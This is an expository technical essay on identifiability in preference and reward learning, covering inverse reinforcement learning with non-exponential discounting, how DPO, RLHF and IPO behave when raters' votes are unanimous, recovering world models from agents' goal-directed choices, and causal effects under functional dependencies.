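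Wrong assumptions about how people discount delayed rewards are an important source of error in inferring their goals. Most methods assume exponential discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$, but hyperbolic discounting, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t), fits human behaviour better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, each one step after the last. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. An observer who assumes optimal behaviour and exponential discounting might conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships.

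Even an observer who correctly models a person's hyperbolic discounting cannot generally work out what that person should do if they discounted exponentially, because several reward functions fit the same behaviour but imply different answers.

A wrong discount factor can also cause large errors. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards in the cat example add nothing to the value of moving to the sofa and staying there. With γ = 0.89, they add about 0.9, or about 900 if Φ is 10,000 instead of 10. Skalse and Abate prove that for all the standard models of behaviour, any error in γ, however small, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. This is a worst-case result, so an observer with good reasons to expect simple or moderate rewards may do better.

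### Noise that exists only in the model

An observer can assume Boltzmann rationality even when the agent is a program that always takes the best action. The assumption gives every choice a positive probability under every reward function, so no single observation can rule out the true one. But the records still contain no mistakes, which the observer would need to infer how strong the program's preferences are.

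Suppose one program values A at 0.01 more than B, and another values it at 100 more. Both always choose A, so their records are identical and any observer must draw the same conclusion about both. With β = 1, the probability of n choices of A in a row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-[Q(A)-Q(B)]}}\right)^n,$$

which keeps rising as the difference grows, so no finite difference fits best. As the record grows from 1,000 choices to 10,000, the observer's lower limit for the difference rises from 5.8 to 8.1. For the program with a difference of 0.01, more data makes the estimate worse.

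A prior can keep the estimate finite, but then the prior mostly determines the upper end of the range. Treating β as unknown doesn't help either, because the records fit a careful agent with a weak preference as well as a careless one with a strong preference. The observer learns that A is at least as good as B, but could also have learned that by assuming the agent chooses optimally.

### Changing the conditions

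Observing the same agent under different conditions can provide evidence that a longer record under the same conditions cannot. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, weighted by λ. Such agents take every action with positive probability. For an observed policy π, every possible reward function has the form

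$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The logarithm is defined only if the agent takes action a with positive probability. The function v gives the value of each state, and the observer can choose any v without contradicting the policy. With ten states and two actions, there are 20 unknown rewards but only ten independent probabilities, which leaves ten unknowns.

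The agent's choices depend on both immediate rewards and the value of what comes later, which makes the two hard to separate. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can separate them by seeing the agent's policies for two discount factors or two environments, if the two cases differ enough. The observer then knows the reward function up to an added constant.

For example, suppose that choosing A instead of B brings an extra reward of x today and y tomorrow, with no later effects. A patient Boltzmann-rational agent with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, so x + 0.9y is about 2. An impatient agent with the same rewards and β but γ = 0.5 chooses A 77% of the time, so x + 0.5y is about 1.2. Solving the two equations gives y = 2 and x = 0.2. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two measurements would change y by 1, so the two discount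 factors need to differ substantially.

If both agents were optimal and always chose A, the observer would learn only that x + 0.9y and x + 0.5y are at least zero. Rewards of zero satisfy both inequalities, so two sets of conditions are not enough here to determine the rewards. The observer needs conditions under which the agent changes its choice. If a program picks A when B comes with a known bonus of 1.9, but picks B when the bonus is 2.1, then A is worth between 1.9 and 2.1 more than B.

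Doubling every reward leaves an optimal agent's choices the same, so the scale of the rewards stays unknown unless a known bonus serves as a unit. Cao and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, if the rewards depend only on the state, an optimal agent's choices in suitably chosen environments can reveal everything about the rewards except their scale and an added constant.

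## What happens to a learned reward when every rater agrees?

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. The developers usually assume that the better answer wins more often but not always, and that a larger majority means a larger difference in quality. If every rater agrees, a larger difference in reward always fits the votes better, so no finite difference fits best. A widely used training method then pushes the losing answer's probability towards zero, however heavily the developers penalise large changes to the model.

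### From votes to rewards

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a reward r and assumes that A beats B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of Boltzmann-rational choice. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1929.

The best-fitting rewards are those that make the observed votes most probable. As with one person's repeated choices, the best-fitting gap between the rewards of two items, A and B, is the logarithm of the observed odds of preferring A. If 99 of 100 raters prefer A, the gap is ln 99, about 4.6. If all 100 prefer A, a larger gap always fits better, so no gap fits best.

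A panel of one rater is always unanimous, and small panels are often unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, five raters will all choose A 33% of the time.

With more than two items, one unanimous pair need not cause a problem. Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists (up to a constant added to every reward) exactly when, in every split of the items into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why. If one group won every comparison between the groups, raising all its rewards by the same amount would always improve the fit. If no item in one group was ever compared with an item in the other, the data couldn't determine how the two groups' rewards relate.

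Suppose A beats B in all 100 comparisons, but B has beaten C and C has beaten A. However the three are split into two groups, each group has a win over the other, so all the gaps are finite. But a single team that always loses breaks the condition. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the example of the Detroit Lions, who won no games in the 2008 American football season.

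### The penalty for leaving a reference policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the votes, then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. They also penalise it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage of training. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

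where y runs over the possible answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from the reference policy. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \lambda\ln[\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)] + \lambda\ln Z$. When we substitute this into the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

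$$\lambda \ln Z - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the sum is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*. The best policy is therefore π\*.

If all rewards are finite, π\* gives positive probability to exactly the answers that have positive reference probability. Training to the optimum therefore changes the answers' probabilities but not the support.

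An infinite reward gap between A and B removes this protection. If the reference policy gives each answer 50%, the penalty for always answering A is λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ. This penalty is finite, so for any λ, a large enough gap outweighs it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the formula for the reward in terms of the best policy. In the difference between two rewards, ln Z cancels:

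$$r_A - r_B = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right].$$

DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts π to make the votes as probable as possible. Training requires no separate reward model and no new samples from the language model. In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better.

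If a share p of raters prefers A, the best fit satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The table shows the result for two answers that are equally probable under the reference policy.

| Raters who prefer A | Best-fitting reward gap | Probability of A, λ = 1 | Probability of A, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
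| 80% | 1.4 | 80% | 53% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 99% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.99% | 72% |
| 100% | no finite value | 100% | 100% |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference even when only one rater in 10,000 disagrees, but it doesn't change where the policy ends up when all raters agree. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identified this failure. In one test, a small program learned from one vote on each pair of three answers, and the votes formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top answer at every penalty strength tested.

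A real training run stops before the probability reaches zero. Each DPO step raises the gap by less than the previous step did, so the final gap depends on how long the run lasts.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward models have the same problem in principle. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less in practice because developers limit how closely the reward model fits the votes. The gaps it learns are then finite, so the penalty still works, whereas DPO lacks this safeguard.

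### Answers that nobody compared

DPO can push the losing answer's probability to zero without making the winning answer likely. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider the case where each answer appears in only one pair, each pair gets one vote, and the policy can set each answer's probability separately. They prove that DPO's loss falls to its minimum as the losers' probabilities go to zero, provided the winners' probabilities stay positive, however small they are.

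Suppose raters compared only answers A and B and chose A, but the policy could also give a third answer, C. The reference policy assigns A and B equal probability, and λ is 1.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 1% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.000001% | about 99.9% | 0.00001 |

DPO scores the second policy higher because A is 100,000 times as probable as B, even though that policy almost always gives an answer that no rater has seen. Changing λ affects how fast training approaches such a policy but doesn't rule it out.

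Fisch and colleagues also analyse a simple language model that ignores word order. When the preferred and rejected answers are similar, training on the pair can move probability from the preferred answer to text that just repeats the words that most distinguish that answer from the rejected one. Real language models share parameters between answers in more complicated ways, so this example doesn't show how often they fail like this.

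### When DPO and RLHF agree

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy if a finite reward fits the votes best and the policy can take any form. Later papers examine cases where these conditions fail or where the shared best policy is unsatisfactory.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a reference policy that strongly favours the worse answer in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Suppose the policy gives A 10% and B 90%, but A's reward is higher by 2, so 88% of raters prefer A. With λ = 1, the best RLHF policy raises A only to 45%, so B is still more likely. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reward gap is large enough to overturn the reference policy's preference.

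That conclusion seems too strong. DPO fitted to an 88% majority also leaves A at 45%, so in this example their condition shows when both methods leave the worse answer ahead. The methods differ if the vote is unanimous, because DPO moves A towards 100% while RLHF with a finite reward does not. Yang and colleagues are right that DPO's loss can fall while the model still gives the worse answer a higher probability, and they propose adding a constraint to prevent this.

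*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also fail when data is unlimited, no vote is unanimous and the reference policy has full support. Its example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, respectively. It starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely.

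If nearly all the votes compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises θ to match their difference in reward. With λ = 10, this lowers the probability of the second answer, which is the best one, from 33% to 30%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. RLHF would lower θ and raise the average reward slightly. DPO would also lower θ if the data compared all three pairs equally often. Gopalan and colleagues add variables to the loss to account for differences in reward that the policy can't represent, so that the result depends less on which pairs raters saw.

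Sometimes no set of rewards can match the votes. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far the rewards fall short. If 80% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4:1 for each pair, so the Bradley–Terry model requires odds of 16:1 for A over C, which means 94% of raters. If the true share preferring A to C is only 80%, a larger language model won't fit the votes any better. Their theory assumes that nearly every preference probability lies strictly between zero and one, which excludes unanimous pairs.

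### Keeping the gap finite

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced as a repair, rewards an answer for its probability of winning a comparison. This probability can't exceed one, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward can grow without limit. For two answers that appear equally often in the data, the change in log-odds relative to the reference policy is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} = \frac{2p-1}{2\lambda}.$$

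A unanimous vote for A raises its log-odds by 1/(2λ) relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy is indifferent and λ = 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 62%. A 99% majority gives almost the same result.

This limit can be too low. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed margin may not overturn a reference policy that favours the worse answer. In the example where A starts at 10%, a unanimous vote would raise it only to about 15% with λ = 1. Fisch and colleagues also found that an extra vote for an answer can reduce its lead. If A beats B and B beats C, IPO puts A two margins above C. Adding a vote for A over C reduces that gap to one and a third margins, because IPO's target gap for every compared pair is one margin.

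Softened labels replace the certainty of a unanimous vote with a target probability below one. Kim and colleagues calculate this target from the difference between the two answers' quality ratings, multiplied by a scale factor. With a scale factor of 0.5, ratings of 8 and 6 give a target of 73%, while ratings of 10 and 2 give 98%. On a conversation benchmark scored from 1 to 10, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.84 before training. After training on AI feedback, it scored 7.53 with softened labels, 7.40 with DPO and 6.50 with IPO. With human feedback, it scored 7.23 with softened labels and 6.49 with DPO. IPO's low score suggests that a finite reward gap alone is not enough, and that the size of the gap matters.

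Reward-model distillation, the method of Fisch and colleagues, trains a reward model first and then fits the policy to the differences between the rewards it gives to different responses. These differences are finite because the reward model outputs finite numbers, but their size depends on how the developers trained it. In a test on summaries, with training data selected to exaggerate raters' preference for short ones, distillation beat both DPO and IPO. On ordinary data about helpfulness, the advantage was small. The best version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

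A prior on the rewards can also keep the gap finite. Yan adds ε imaginary wins in each direction to every pair that was compared, which acts much like a prior. If all n raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap becomes ln((n + ε)/ε). With ε = 1, this is 0.7 after one vote and 4.6 after 100, so more evidence produces a larger gap. The choice of ε also affects the size of the gaps. In an example with four teams, Yan's ranking stayed the same for every ε from 0.001 to 2, but the ratio of the strongest team's strength to the weakest's fell from 2,000 to 2.

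| Repair | Change in log-odds after n unanimous votes for A | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1/(2λ) | The penalty |
| Softened labels | km/λ | The quality ratings, their scale and the penalty |
| Distillation | Reward model's gap/λ | The reward model's training and the penalty |
| ε imaginary wins each way | ln((n + ε)/ε)/λ | The number of votes, ε and the penalty |

### Widening the coverage

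A finite gap between A and B doesn't determine the probability of C. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that if the data never include C, IPO has infinitely many best policies. These policies agree on the ratio of A's probability to B's, but they can give C any probability below 1. Their proof that IPO has a unique solution therefore assumes that the data and the reference policy have the same support. The corresponding proof for distillation assumes that the data can include every pair of possible answers.

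Fisch and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty with the two policies reversed:

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

This penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any answer that has positive probability under the reference policy, so it prevents the policy from dropping B. It also discourages the policy from moving nearly all its probability to C. But in their summary experiments, DPO with this penalty did no better than the methods based on distillation.

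Developers can instead collect votes on fresh samples from the model as it trains. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that methods that use a fixed set of comparisons, such as DPO and IPO, need data that cover the answers of every policy they might consider, while methods that sample during training need to cover only the best policy's answers. If DPO starts to favour C, fresh samples will contain C, and raters can vote against it.

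Fresh samples don't limit the gap if the new votes are also unanimous. More raters per pair would help if some people prefer B. If 20% do, the chance that 20 raters all choose A is about 1%. But developers have to collect those votes while the model still produces B often enough for raters to see it.

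## When do deterministic choices tell an observer more than random ones?

Watching an agent repeat the same best choice reveals little about what it values. An observer who can change the agent's goal learns much more, because the point at which the choice switches can reveal a number. Random choices make that point harder to locate. Determinism in the agent's surroundings can also help. If recorded facts fully determine a hidden cause, an analyst may be able to correct for it without measuring it.

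### Finding a probability from a switch

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observer knows the environment and infers the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the observer knows the agent's goals and infers the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that an action in one state leads to another state.

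Suppose a warehouse robot can press a button that opens a door with probability p = 0.3. The observer doesn't know p and can't watch the door, but can give the robot goals and see its first move. The observer offers a goal that the robot can reach in two ways:

- turn left, then press the button 100 times and have the door open at most k times
- turn right, then press the button 100 times and have the door open more than k times.

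The robot's first turn commits it to one of the two, so it should pick the more likely one. The observer repeats the question with a larger k each time.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 98% | Right |
| 25 | 16% | 84% | Right |
| 29 | 46% | 54% | Right |
| 30 | 55% | 45% | Left |
| 35 | 88% | 12% | Left |

An optimal robot switches at k = 30, and the observer estimates p as 30/100 = 0.30. The robot switches at the median number of openings, which differs from the mean, np, by at most one, so the estimate is off by at most 0.01.

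The robot doesn't have to be optimal. Richens and colleagues give it a failure rate δ, which means that its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If a deterministic robot turns left, "at most k" must then be at least 1 − δ times as likely as "more than k". The observer uses the smallest k at which the robot turns left, k\*, and the error satisfies

$$\left|\frac{k^*}{n} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

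With n = 100 and p = 0.3, this is 0.046 for δ = 0 and 0.059 for δ = 0.4. The formula is conservative. If a robot with δ = 0.4 switches at 30, an exact binomial calculation puts p between 0.28 and 0.32.

Rare events are harder to detect. If the door opens less than 0.7% of the time, 100 presses will most likely produce no openings. An optimal robot then turns left even at k = 0, and the observer estimates p as zero. The observer can distinguish such a small probability from zero only by using goals with more presses.

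### What replaces random actions

For any one goal, the robot gives one first move probability one and the other probability zero. Its first move varies only when the goal changes, and this variation helps the observer much as varied environments help an observer infer rewards. With a single value of k, the observer would learn only which side of the switch the robot was on.

The goals must also involve more than one step. To get the best immediate result, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. A question about 100 presses requires the robot to make a correct comparison based on the size of p.

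The theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other state by some sequence of actions. This resembles full support, but it concerns the environment instead of the policy. If the first press always jammed the door for good and trapped the robot, the robot could never complete 100 presses. Both ways of reaching the goal would have probability zero, so all first moves would be equally good and the observer would learn nothing. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and an agent that can see the current state.

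An agent has to acquire knowledge of its environment before its choices can reveal it. In their experiments, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in an environment with 20 states and five actions, so the agents' deterministic choices passed on what they had learned from random exploration. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

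The evidence that the robot has knowledge comes from its competence across many goals. Determinism alone is not enough, since a robot that always turns left is also deterministic. If the robot were competent only relative to its own beliefs, and wrongly believed that the door opened 60% of the time, it would switch near 60, and the method would recover that belief instead of the true probability.

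### How a random agent can hide its ignorance

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but the guarantee is weaker and requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that flips a coin for its first move shows why. The chances of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to one, so the robot succeeds half the time if it acts well afterwards. Even the best robot's success rate is at most one, so the coin-flipper's failure rate on these goals is never above one half. But the odds of its first move are the same for every k and every p, so an observer can't learn p from that move.

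At a failure rate of 0.4, a robot may still flip a coin as long as the better option has no more than an 83% chance of success. The observer can be sure which first move the robot will favour only when the difference is larger than that. For n presses, Cifuentes proves an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac1n, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for p = 0.3 and 100 presses.

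| Failure rate δ | Largest error, deterministic agent | Largest error, random agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 |
| 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.165 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | No guarantee |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | No guarantee |

The two papers use n differently. In the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, n is the goal's depth, or number of sub-goals. Each press counts as two sub-goals and the first move as one, so 100 presses have a depth of 201. In Cifuentes's formula, n is the number of presses. Putting n = 100 into both published formulas therefore compares about 50 presses with 100. At a failure rate of 0.4, this gives 0.084 and 0.109, which understates the difference by about half.

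Part of the remaining difference could come from the proofs, which use different inequalities. But exact binomial calculations also favour the deterministic agent. If the switch is at 30 and δ is 0.4, p lies between 0.28 and 0.32 for a deterministic robot and between 0.25 and 0.35 for a random one. The observer of a random robot also has to ask each question many times to find out which first move is more common.

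Random mistakes helped with reward inference because the observer knew how a mistake's frequency depended on the reward lost by making it. Cifuentes assumes only that the agent is competent. If the observer knew that the robot was Boltzmann-rational, and knew its β, it could calculate p from the exact frequency of left turns at a single k.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals can work for deterministic agents. For example, the observer can ask the robot to choose between an opening on the first press and several failures in a row. An optimal robot prefers the opening (a 30% chance) to four failures (24%), but prefers three failures (34%) to the opening. From these two choices, the observer can infer that p, the chance of an opening on each press, is between 0.276 and 0.318.

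The theorem for random agents holds even if the agent can't tell the states apart. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that moves at random will eventually reach the button as often as it needs to. It only has to know which first move gives it the better chance. However, the goals must refer to what really happens, because if they referred only to what the robot sees, and everything looked the same, it could do perfectly well without knowing p.

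### Agents that are good at only some goals

No realistic agent is competent at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal deterministic agent that considers only its goal and the current state will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some sufficiently long goal. Small weaknesses can compound. An agent that does 1% worse than the best agent at each of 300 stages has about 5% of the best agent's chance of finishing.

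Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes in n tries and exactly r + 1. For an optimal agent, the choice depends on whether p is below (r + 1)/(n + 1). If δ is below one half, the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

This is a large improvement for nearly optimal agents. With 100 tries, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.007, compared with 0.046 for the original method. At δ = 0.4 it is worse, at 0.445 compared with 0.059. The second term doesn't shrink with more tries, because neighbouring counts have almost the same probability. The chance of exactly 30 openings is 8.7% and the chance of exactly 31 is 8.4%, so a slightly careless robot may choose either.

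For n = 100, Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67% for their method and 5.31% for the original method. But their algorithm uses 100 tries, while n in the original formula is goal depth. With 100 tries in both, the original method's bound falls to about 3.7%, still much higher than 0.67%.

The method also needs the true value of p, for example from a simulator, because it certifies a transition only if p lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. An auditor who has the true value doesn't need the estimate, but the check shows which parts of the environment the agent has learned. Lu and colleagues prove that choices alone can't show this, because if an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same choices would count as good.

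In a maze with 625 states, the agent collected a key and opened a door by nearly the best route when both were placed at transitions that passed the check. When a pen and paper were placed at transitions that failed the check, the agent wandered and often got stuck in loops.

### A hidden cause that follows a rule

In causal inference, determinism can help if it applies to the right variable. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) calls a variable functional if its direct causes determine it completely. The analyst doesn't need to know the rule. For example, it is useful to know that a person's country determines the legal driving age, even without a list of the ages.

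One of their graphs has four variables, which can be read as the clinic a patient attends (A), the clinic's working conditions (B), whether the patient gets a drug (X) and whether the patient recovers (Y). The clinic affects the conditions, the conditions affect both who gets the drug and who recovers, and the drug affects recovery. The analyst has records of A, X and Y but not B. Suppose there are two clinics, each with half of the patients.

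| Clinic | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 40% |

Overall, 82% of treated patients and 48% of untreated patients recover. The gap is mostly because clinic 1 gives the drug more often and has better results with or without it. If the clinic determines the working conditions, all patients at the same clinic have the same conditions. The analyst can then use the clinic in place of the conditions in the adjustment formula, and finds a recovery rate of 70% if everyone gets the drug and 60% if nobody does.

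If conditions vary from day to day, the same records could come from a drug that does nothing. Suppose everyone recovers on good days and nobody does on bad days. At clinic 1, 90% of treated patients and 80% of untreated ones come on good days. At clinic 2, the shares are 50% and 40%. The table would be the same, so the effect is not identifiable unless the analyst knows that B is functional.

Chen and Darwiche turn this reasoning into a general procedure. They remove a hidden functional variable from the graph and draw an arrow from each of its direct causes to each of its direct effects. In this example, the new graph has arrows from the clinic to the drug and to recovery, and the usual methods apply. An analyst who records all the direct causes of a functional variable often doesn't need to measure the variable itself, provided it is neither a treatment nor an outcome. Leaving it unmeasured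 can save money or protect privacy.

The drug itself must not follow such a rule, because positivity would then fail. The rule for B must also depend on recorded facts. Chen and Darwiche prove that knowing about functional dependencies adds nothing if every functional variable has at least one hidden direct cause. An analyst can describe any random variable as a function of its known causes and a hidden random number. A program that chooses with an unrecorded random seed is deterministic in this sense, but the analyst can't use that fact.

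### Stating which zeros are forbidden

Identification methods commonly assume that every combination of recorded values has positive probability, which conflicts with functional dependencies. If the analyst also recorded the working conditions, clinic 1 would never appear with clinic 2's conditions, so no model could satisfy both the dependency and the positivity assumption. The effect would then count as identifiable only because there would be no models that could give different values for it.

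Chen and Darwiche avoid this by stating the positivity conditions as part of the question. Each condition has the form P(S | Z) > 0, meaning that every value of S has positive probability given any value of Z that can occur. An effect has constrained identifiability if it is the same in all models that fit the graph, meet the listed conditions and produce the same observed distribution. In a version for functional variables, the models must also follow the stated dependencies.

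For the clinics, the single condition P(X | A) > 0 is enough. It requires each clinic to treat some patients and leave others untreated, but allows the zeros that arise because each clinic has only one set of conditions. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a single treatment can affect the outcome, the effect is not identifiable in this sense unless the assumed positivity conditions guarantee that every value of the treatment has positive probability.

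*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) extends the definition of identifiability to any restriction on the models, including one that fixes the exact distribution of the recorded variables. An effect that the graph alone doesn't identify may be identifiable for one particular distribution. In one of the paper's examples, some terms in the calculation depend on hidden variables, but the outcome of interest has probability zero in those cases, so the terms are multiplied by zero and the analyst doesn't need to know them.
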